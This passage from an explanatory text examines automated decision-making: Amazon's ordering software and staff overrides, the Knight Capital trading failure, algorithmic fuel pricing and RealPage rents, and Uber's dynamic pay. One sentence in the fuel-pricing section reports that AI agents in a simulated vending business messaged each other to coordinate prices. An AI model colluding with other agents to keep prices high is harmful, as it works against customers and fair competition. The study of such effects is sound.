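The vendor managers who stayed became auditors, according to a second excerpt from Kantrowitz's book, published in TheWrap as *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*. Herbrich said that their job shifted from choosing how many units to buy to finding which of the algorithm's inputs were wrong. When the forecasting system was missing predictions for products as simple as white socks, he ordered a review that found 58,000 color categories, many of them misspellings. Standardizing the colors fixed the forecasts. Control over the data gives staff influence because they can correct a type of error, but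 it doesn't give them a say in a particular order.

Many others became product or program managers, developing new products and services. Some went to work for the brands on the other side of the negotiation. Kwon started a company that helps fashion and beauty merchants sell on Amazon and other platforms. One former vendor manager, whom Kantrowitz calls Tim, knew of categories whose staff had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years.

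### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Amazon still used the phrase in 2022, when Bhatia and a colleague gave a talk titled "Hands-off-the-wheel automation". Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited* describes the talk's subject as a system that decides what to buy, how much, and where to put it. The methods have since changed. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Amazon on software that learns an ordering policy from past data, with known features of good policies built in.

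Alibaba has automated its retail buying at least as far as Amazon. *DeepStock* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that by October 2025 managed replenishment for every product Alibaba sold in its own consumer retail business. Earlier learning systems often placed orders that people found hard to interpret, so the designers built in base stock, a target for the total of goods on the shelf and goods on their way. This is the same rule that fixed the stockroom with the forgotten truck.

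Amazon now sells this kind of automation to other businesses. *Before Billions of Agents Run, Amazon Taught Agents to Manage Stock and Hire* (Li Xinma, 2026), an article in Chinese, describes a supply chain product that Amazon's cloud division launched in April 2026, with six AI agents and a forecasting model from Amazon's own system. At first the agents advise and a person decides. As the customer grows used to them, the agents take over standardized, low-risk decisions. Amazon's buyers went through a similar sequence a decade earlier. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced in September that merchants on the marketplace could have an assistant restock and reprice their goods around the clock. The merchant sets the limits and can inspect a record of every action.

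Supplier negotiation is only partly automatic. In January 2026, while waiting for a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs, Amazon asked some suppliers for discounts of up to 30 percent and brought some talks forward by several weeks, according to consultants who negotiate for the brands, cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Seeks Supplier Discounts Amid Ongoing Tariff Fight*. Executives presumably chose that strategy, even if software handled the details. Amazon Science's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* describes research on automating more of the process. In this scheme, software agents for Amazon and a supplier plan six weeks ahead, and the mechanism issues each week's purchase order without the supplier having to reveal its costs.

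None of these documents gives the share of orders that Amazon's staff still change. It can also be hard to find out why the system made a decision. Suppliers and others ask why they have more stock than before, or why a product is in stock less often. Salal Humair, a vice president on the supply chain team, told Amazon Science that each question took hundreds of person-hours to answer. A buyer who must justify an override would need the same kind of answer, probably within a day.

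### Field evidence on overrides

Firms restrict discretion partly because the average override often loses money. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at an American car parts retailer. A tool flagged slow-selling parts for removal from stores, but the company's merchants rejected more than half of its choices and kept the parts on the shelf. For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' decisions in most stores and the tool's recommendations in a randomly selected minority. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

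That average combines very different results for old and new parts. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent on parts that were new to the market. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use. Car owners get replacements from dealers while their cars are under warranty, so early demand never appears in the retailer's records. The manufacturers who supply the dealers can see this demand, and the merchants talked to those manufacturers constantly.

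Suppose, for illustration, that new parts brought in 5 percent of profit. Overrides on them would have raised total profit by 0.05 × 23 = 1.15 percent, and overrides on older parts must have lowered it by 6.92 percent to produce the overall loss of 5.77 percent. A retailer that allowed overrides only on new parts would have gained 1.15 percent. Banning every override would have avoided the loss but given up that gain.

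Hiring offers a second case. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015, revised 2017) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test scored each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers stayed about 25 percent longer after a firm adopted the test. The longer stays mattered because the median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training.

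The economists then asked whether managers who overruled the test more often made better hires. For each lower-scoring applicant a manager hired, they counted one exception for every higher-scoring applicant left unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. If ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs and the manager hires two greens and a yellow, eight greens are left unhired, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so the rate is 8/30, or 27 percent. The average across applicant pools was 22 percent. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures 6 to 7 percent shorter for the people they hired.

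The result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because managers chose when to overrule the test. The data also lack job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she had ignored them. In one of several checks on this, Hoffman and colleagues compared red applicants hired as exceptions with green applicants from the same pool who were passed over and hired in a later month. The greens stayed about 14 percent longer. The economists also found no sign that exceptions produced more output per hour. They caution that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that taking it away could demoralize them.

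Both studies predate the current generation of AI. More recent evidence comes from Zalando, a large European fashion retailer, where an algorithm sets each product's discount in each country to maximize profit subject to a revenue target. Category managers can replace its price with a lower one, but they apply the same discount in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments that blocked some of these overrides without telling the category managers. The first lasted 15 days, covered about 33,000 products and included only the half of the overrides that a forecast of profit margins rated worst. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides of every quality. The table gives the effects on the products whose prices managers had tried to change.

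| Effect of blocking | Worst-rated half of overrides | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237 percent is large partly because these products earned little to begin with. The second experiment is better evidence on whether a firm should ban overrides. Blocking all of them reduced Zalando's revenue and brought no clear gain in profit, because blocking the better-rated half, which had been making money, reduced profit. The managers often knew about a shift in fashion that the sales data did not yet show. The test lasted only two weeks, though, and a discount that looks wasteful in one week may clear stock that nobody would want by the end of the season. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

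Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only overrides that are forecast to perform badly. On their evidence, this would be more profitable than blocking all overrides or none. It would also give the software more control, because the company's algorithms would determine whether a manager could change the prices they set. If a manager overrides a price because she knows something that makes the forecast wrong, the filter may block her correction because it relies on that same forecast.

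Overrides can also prevent rare, expensive errors, a benefit that an average over ordinary weeks will mostly leave out. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe how automatic pricing raised a textbook's price to $23 million, and how a fault priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. A person who catches one such error can save more than she loses on many poor overrides.

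### How a restriction could make later overrides worse

If a firm finds that overrides lose money and limits them, its staff will get less practice, which could make their remaining overrides worse. The next measurement would then seem to justify a tighter limit.

The first step is well supported, at least for the average override in these firms. The evidence that discretion then narrows comes mainly from Amazon, where employees describe it directly, but neither journalist reports an experiment there on the value of overrides. This narrowing is not inevitable. After the car parts experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha began working with the retailer on ways to base decisions on both the merchants' judgment and the tool's output.

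When software places the orders, buyers almost by definition get less practice. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said Herbrich meant the numbers only as an example. Even with 10,000 products, a buyer who works 40 hours a week has about 14 seconds a week for each one.

The claim that buyers' later overrides get worse is still conjecture, because none of these studies followed the same buyers as their discretion shrank. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4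 percent afterward. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. Still, it suggests that a skill can fade within months even in people who have used it thousands of times.

Automation bias can do damage even if people keep their skills. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent. A buyer with the same bias would make few bad overrides, but she would also miss the cases where she should have overridden the system.

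Buyers could lose information even sooner than skill. The car parts merchants did well on new products because they talked to suppliers, and Amazon's portal replaced many such conversations. Even a vendor manager with good judgment can't improve the forecast if she no longer hears about an advertising campaign. If the car parts retailer cut its merchants off from suppliers in the same way, a repeat of the experiment might find that overrides lost money on new parts too. The finding would be correct, and executives could reasonably stop allowing overrides altogether without noticing that their earlier decision had helped cause the losses.

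There are also reasons to doubt this spiral. Having to justify an override may discourage careless ones, so the rest are better on average. Amazon Science also reports that the company's forecasting model can now handle products with little sales history, which is where the car parts merchants had their advantage. Overrides might then lose value because the forecasts improved, even if the buyers' judgment didn't decline. A firm could separate these explanations by letting a randomly chosen group of buyers keep ordering by hand and comparing their overrides with everyone else's, but if the software is better, the firm would have to accept worse decisions during the test.

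### Whether automation frees people for better work

Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, told Kantrowitz that automation freed people from repetitive work for "tasks that are about invention". In Amazon (2020), a summary of an article by Kantrowitz, the company said that the purpose was to reassign people to new products, not to eliminate jobs. The many moves into product management support this account, as do workers' comments to Bloomberg that they were happy to give up the tedious parts of their work.

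People could also spend some of the freed time on the decisions they make best. George Mason University suggests that the car parts merchants might choose which products to carry while the algorithm allocates them among stores. The merchants would then have fewer choices to make and more time to talk to suppliers. Most of Amazon's reassignments instead took away buyers' influence over what the company orders, though a buyer who becomes a product manager may have a more interesting job and more influence over the company's future.

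The promise of reassignment has also weakened. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 memo about AI that "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce" (Fortune, 2025). The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October and another 16,000 in January. Fortune (2026) notes that its explanations shifted. A memo announcing the October cuts cited "transformative technology", while Jassy told investors they were about culture. Most of the October cuts fell on middle managers, and the totals do not show how many of those laid off had once been buyers.

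## Automated trading and fuel pricing: results that no manager decided

An order for detergent takes days to arrive, so a buyer at Amazon who notices a mistake has time to correct it. Software that trades shares can make thousands of purchases before anyone reads a warning. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a trading program ran out of control for about 45 minutes. Its staff wanted to stop the program and could disconnect it. The owners of German petrol stations had plenty of time to switch off pricing software that seems to have raised prices, but the higher prices earned them money.

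### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send orders for 100 at a time, while a counter added up the purchases and stopped the router at 1,000. This was a feedback loop, with the customer's order as its target.

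The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated the failure. According to its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would, if activated, keep sending child orders however many shares it had already bought.

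In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The firm installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. The same flag therefore started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

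At 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending a group of employees emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server worked on 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the market had filled them, but this information never reached the router, which made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors who traded them that morning got better or worse prices than they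 otherwise would have.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block orders. If the position grew at a steady rate to its final $6.65 billion, it passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

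The technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, presumably because undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a new fault. But the fault was in the older Power Peg code, which was still on those servers, and incoming orders with the reused flag now activated it there too.

### How much time there is to intervene

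Intervention works only if people can detect, diagnose and stop a fault before it causes a larger loss than the firm can bear. If a fault costs *r* dollars a minute and the firm can bear a loss of *L* dollars, people have *L*/*r* minutes for all three steps. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the router ran, so a firm willing to lose $50 million would have had about five minutes.

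Because of the emails, Knight had nearly an hour and a half to detect the fault before losing any money. Once trading began, diagnosis was the slow step, and Knight could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterward. The SEC found that the technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

Disconnecting costs money because customers' orders go unfilled. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost Knight $2 million, and diagnosing the problem would have taken ten minutes. If the fault were real, waiting for the diagnosis would have cost $100 million, at $10 million a minute. Disconnecting at once would therefore have had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a real fault was above about 2 percent. A technician might still have hesitated, because the firm would know who had caused a needless shutdown, much as Amazon's managers knew which buyer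 had changed an order.

An automatic limit can stop trading faster than any person. Knight already had such limits for some strategies of one trading group, and a 2010 SEC rule required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset limits for the whole firm. People make the decision in advance, when they choose the limit. This leaves them less discretion during trading, but they could exercise little at 1,500 trades a second anyway.

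Knight also had people who were formally responsible for its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could send bad orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certification of the firm's controls, after reviews that had never covered a possible router malfunction. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the 2010 rule.

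### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, so that drivers can look up the cheapest station nearby. The government introduced the rule partly because it suspected stations of keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. But Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that pricing software can use the same reports to monitor rivals. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Its developers say most customers let it run without human intervention.

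Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the reports to study how the software affected competition between 2016 and 2018. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest shift. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

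Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because owners might buy the software when local conditions are changing, or better managers might be more likely to buy it. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, predicting each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidize software or train staff, and it presumably does not base this policy on conditions at any single station.

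At stations with no competitor in their postal code, the average margin, which is the difference between the retail and wholesale price, did not change significantly after they adopted the software. Margins also did not change where two stations competed and only one adopted it. When both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, but the increase began only about a year after both had the software.

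The study has gone through several versions. Clark and Ershov, two of its four authors, describe a later one that used four measures, including reactions to the oil price and local weather, and counted about 20 percent of stations as adopters. That version put the increase at almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, but Ershov gave the figure as 30 percent in a talk for the research institute MSI (2024). In the final article, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) also find that margins rise in these small markets only if every station adopts.

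### How two stations can reach a high price without an agreement

Suppose stations A and B face each other across a road and together sell 1,000 litres an hour. If their prices are equal, they split the sales evenly. If one is 2 cents cheaper, it sells 800 litres and the other sells 200.

| | A's profit per hour | B's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both take a margin of 12 cents | €60 | €60 |
| A cuts to 10 cents, B stays at 12 | €80 | €24 |
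| Both take a margin of 10 cents | €50 | €50 |

If A cuts its price, it earns €20 an hour more until B responds. Once B matches the cut, A earns €10 an hour less than it did at the start. If B's owner takes ten hours to notice and respond, A gains €200 first, and the low prices would have to last another 20 hours to cancel that gain. If B's software matches the cut in three minutes, A gains €1 and loses it within the next six minutes. If both stations use programs that learn from their own results, both programs will learn that cutting prices does not pay.

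This explains why high prices last, but not how the stations reach them. If both are at 10 cents and A tries 12, it earns €24 an hour instead of €50 until B follows. With software, A can try the higher price for just three minutes and lose only €1.30. If both programs happen to try 12 cents at the same time, each station earns more than before and has a reason to stay at that price. Learning this could take many attempts, which would fit the year's delay. Neither owner has to contact the other or even know what the programs have learned. AI agents that can write to each other can coordinate prices more directly, and some have done so in a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench Arena.

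The German prices changed in a similar way. Assad and colleagues found that where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

### Other explanations for the higher margins

Stations with no local competitor saw no significant increase in margins with the software, and their highest prices fell somewhat. If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, it should have helped these stations too.

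Prices among competitors can rise without programs learning to punish price cuts. Assad and colleagues cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which prices can rise without collusion when firms choose pricing algorithms instead of individual prices. They also cite work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, in which programs make correlated mistakes while searching for the best price. Neighboring stations may also have bought the same software, and it may have used data from one to set prices for the other. Assad and colleagues could not test this directly, because nobody outside the industry knows which station uses which software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software stations use.

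The way the economists identified adopters also limits what the study can prove. A station that began a price war or hired a more attentive manager might change its prices more often and respond faster without adopting automated pricing. Because the economists used response speed to identify adopters, it is unsurprising that adopters respond quickly to price cuts, but this does not explain why they treat cuts differently from rises.

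According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, the 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues found statistically significant effects only with the instrumental variable. Assad and colleagues expected a simple comparison to understate the effect, and they got similar results when they used local broadband quality to predict adoption instead. Still, if a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, the main method could wrongly attribute the result to software.

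People may also use such software less effectively than simulations suggest. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but the experiment found only limited evidence of more collusion. The German study gives good evidence that margins rose where all the local competitors changed how they set prices. Its evidence that programs learned to avoid competition is more indirect, though the year's delay is hard to explain if the software just predicted demand better from the start.

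### RealPage and apartment rents

Many competing landlords in the American rental market used the same vendor, RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends apartment rents. ProPublica published an investigation of the software in 2022, and renters soon sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants.

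The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the government's allegations that RealPage collected confidential information from landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to their competitors. Some of the software's rules also allegedly favored increases, because it would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data but could go above the corresponding ceiling. The government also alleged that landlords who used the software discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organized, and that both RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align the landlords' prices.

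If these allegations are true, the mechanism was quite different from two programs learning separately by watching public prices. Clark and Ershov call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, because competitors coordinate through a company in the middle without having to contact each other. People also decided much more of the outcome. A landlord may not have chosen each rent, but RealPage chose to pool the data and to make the lower limit on rents firmer than the upper limit.

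RealPage and the Justice Department settled in November 2025. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that one of the company's lawyers complained of misinformation about the software. The settlement bars the software, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code.

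Several terms protect landlords' formal authority over rents. RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one. Landlords who let the software apply its recommendations automatically must set the conditions themselves. They must also set how far a rent may move beyond the floor or ceiling, with the same allowance in both directions. But the terms can't ensure that landlords use this authority, and those who are pleased with their rents have little reason to.

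Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported that a group favoring stricter enforcement criticized the deal, but a federal judge in North Carolina approved it that May. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved the renters' separate settlements, worth nearly $360 million, with RealPage and other defendants. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court did not decide who was right.

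According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the Tennessee judge ruled that five state attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but could not bring claims on behalf of residents because the renters' settlements had resolved those claims.

### When the owner has no reason to intervene

Knight's router was losing the firm money, so the firm wanted to stop it but could not do so in time. A petrol station's owner has a year or more to notice that his margins are rising, and he can change the price whenever he likes, but he sees the rise as a sign that the software is working. He chose profit as the target, though he may never have decided to stop competing with the station across the road. Drivers pay the higher prices and cannot change the program's settings. The better alarm or faster off switch that would have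 helped Knight would not help them.

Someone outside the firm would have to intervene on their behalf, and the law makes this difficult. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between rivals, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries. The RealPage settlement restricts shared data and features that align rents. It would not prevent independent programs at two petrol stations from learning to keep prices high, because the programs can do this using only each other's posted prices.

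Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software before firms use it, by simulating a rival's price cut and checking whether the program retaliates to keep prices high. Investigators can examine a program's rules, unlike a manager's private pricing strategy. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has raised the possibility of making a firm accused of collusion prove that its algorithm did not contribute to it, and of extending liability to the companies that supply the expertise behind the algorithm.

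Testing before use would also avoid the long delays of a lawsuit. The renters' settlements cover people who paid rent from October 2018, eight years before the court approved them.

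## Uber's automated pay and job allocation

Uber's software sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for a trip and selects which driver is offered it, whereas pricing software at a petrol station affects only what customers pay. Drivers may refuse any trip, so they formally decide whether to work for the pay offered. But Uber decides how many seconds they have to answer and whether they can see the passenger's fare.

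### How Uber offers and prices a trip

When a passenger enters a destination, the software estimates the distance and duration, quotes a fare and offers the trip to a nearby driver. In Uber's early years in Britain, drivers could check their pay because the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. Vladimir, who has driven in London since 2016, could put the miles and minutes into a spreadsheet and get the exact figure. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, collects his account and those of ten other platform workers.

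Surge pricing added a feedback loop to the formula. When requests exceed the supply of drivers, the software raises fares, which deters some passengers and draws more drivers onto the road. When Uber's commission was a fixed percentage of the fare, a higher fare raised the driver's pay in proportion.

Uber later separated the passenger's fare from the driver's pay, starting in the United States. In June 2016 it began quoting American passengers a price before the trip, and Fortune (2016) reported drivers' complaints that the change shortchanged them. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber sometimes charged passengers less than the standard fare without lowering the driver's pay, which an executive defended as a way to offer affordable fares in more places. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), by 2022 Uber had stopped paying drivers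 in several American cities by time and distance alone and was using an algorithm to calculate their pay from "several factors". Uber pointed out that drivers would see the pay and the destination before accepting a trip, which they had long asked for.

Uber introduced this system, called dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and in the rest of Britain by that summer, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). The system's inputs include the pickup and drop-off points, the time, and the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber does not disclose the others.

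Suppose a trip covers eight miles and takes 40 minutes. If the formula is £2 plus £1.25 a mile and 20 pence a minute, the fare is £2 + £10 + £8 = £20. The table compares four ways of pricing this trip. All amounts here and in the table are invented.

| | Passenger pays | Driver gets | Uber keeps | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 25% commission | £20 | £15 | £5 | 25% |
| Same formula, surge of 1.5 | £30 | £22.50 | £7.50 | 25% |
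| Dynamic, busy evening | £30 | £16 | £14 | 47% |
| Dynamic, quiet afternoon | £14 | £15 | −£1 | −7% |

On the busy evening, many people want a ride but many drivers are also waiting nearby, so Uber can charge £30 without paying the driver much more than usual. On the quiet afternoon, it loses a pound on the ride, perhaps to keep the passenger from trying a rival.

Real trips can closely resemble the third row. An American driver named Vance showed The Markup a 20.9-mile trip for which the passenger paid $30. He got $14, Uber got $13 and the rest was sales tax. At his previous average of about a dollar a mile, he would have earned $21. A single trip chosen by the driver is poor evidence about the average, but drivers have had trouble collecting better evidence. Uber removed the passenger's fare from British drivers' weekly statements and bars them from asking passengers about it. Mission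 Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that drivers there could no longer see the fare either.

### What 258 drivers' records show

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, got around this by using data protection law, which gives people in the UK and the EU a right to the personal data a company holds about them. It obtained Uber's files on 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Binns and colleagues worked with the organization for two years and held a workshop where 15 drivers helped decide what to measure. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time.

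Uber drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count as working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. On the tribunal's definition, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance. On Uber's definition, it fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

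The difference between these declines suggests that longer waits did most of the damage. Pay per logged-in hour is pay per busy hour times the share of time that is busy:

- before: £37.01 × 0.60 ≈ £22.20
- after: £35.91 × 0.53 ≈ £19.06

If drivers had stayed busy 60 percent of the time, their pay would have fallen by only about 66 pence an hour, not £3.14. This calculation is rough. Binns and colleagues estimate that waiting time has increased by just over an hour a week since 2022, less than these percentages imply for a full-time driver. But they found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

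Uber doesn't pay drivers for time spent waiting, so an extra driver costs it little and gets passengers a car sooner. Drivers at the workshop blamed their long waits on a recruitment drive. If they were right, much of the loss came from a decision about how many drivers to admit rather than from the pricing formula, though higher fares may also have reduced demand.

Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent. On some trips Uber took more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The mean share stayed at 25 percent, which supports Uber's statement that its share has been stable. Uber can still collect more money at the same mean share if it takes larger shares of larger fares. For example, if it keeps 40 percent of a £40 fare and 10 percent of a £10 fare, its mean share is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. Binns and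 colleagues found this pattern in the data. The more the passenger paid per minute, the larger Uber's share was and the less the driver earned per minute. The University of Oxford (2025) highlighted this result when it announced the study.

The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. This increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing, because the earlier period starts in January 2020, when Uber still took 20 percent, and the study does not describe the two amounts as adjusted for inflation.

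The researchers also tested whether experience still helped a driver guess what a trip would pay. They trained linear models on more than 60 features of each trip, such as distance and time of day, and scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, while one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer help them.

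The score of −54 probably exaggerates the break. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, so the older patterns had not vanished. Uber changed the contents of some data fields in February 2022, which may have distorted the models trained on that year's data. The new system was regular enough to learn, since a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. Drivers can't weigh 60 features in the few seconds they have to decide, but with time they could learn the new patterns much as they learned the old ones.

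For 114 drivers, the records covered the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, which is better evidence of a widespread decline than of growing inequality. The study presents it as growing inequality because the two groups had earned similar amounts before and then diverged. But the researchers sorted the drivers by whether their pay had fallen, so the groups would have diverged even if the differences were pure luck. The two groups' pay partly converged again toward the end of 2024, as it would if luck played some part. The drivers who did better tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, but the study found no clear difference in their hours or experience.

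### Whether dynamic pricing caused the decline

The 258 drivers volunteered through an organization that campaigns against Uber's pay system, and they are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. They resemble the wider workforce in sex and, roughly, in age. But the study used only files received from October 2023 onward, when dynamic pricing was already in place. Drivers whose pay had just dropped had the most reason to sign up, so the sample may exaggerate the drop.

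Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. They had no comparable group of drivers who stayed on the old system, and demand, traffic and the size of the workforce all changed over the same years. The starting date is also uncertain. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says that Uber made its UK commission variable in 2022. If so, the "before" year already included part of the change, but the researchers can't check this in the files because they lack usable passenger fares for that year.

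Inflation probably accounts for some of the decline too. The 114 drivers' average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The study describes this as a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although £1.45 is less than £3.14, probably because only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation, which was unusually high in Britain at the time. If so, part of the fall from £22.20 reflects pay not keeping up with prices. Drivers are just as much poorer either way, but a company can hold pay down while prices rise without using an algorithm.

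*Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (TaxiPoint, 2025) reports that Uber does not recognize the study's figures. The company says that UK drivers earned over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each driver gets a weekly summary of how fares were split. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers work or they work longer. Uber gave no hourly figure in its reply, though it has every driver's records and could publish one.

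Two later studies also find losses. *Researchers Accuse Uber of Using Opaque Algorithm To Dramatically Boost Its Profits*, Slashdot's summary of a Guardian article, reports that researchers at Columbia Business School concluded that Uber raised fares and cut driver pay "systematically, selectively, and opaquely". Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that the consultancy Oxera estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and £3.44 an hour in real terms. Oxera put the loss for affected Dutch drivers at €7,500 a year since 2022. Worker Info Exchange International commissioned these estimates for a lawsuit it filed in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, and describes them as preliminary in its claim. They are averages for "affected" drivers, so they don't show what the typical driver lost.

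### How job allocation can change pay

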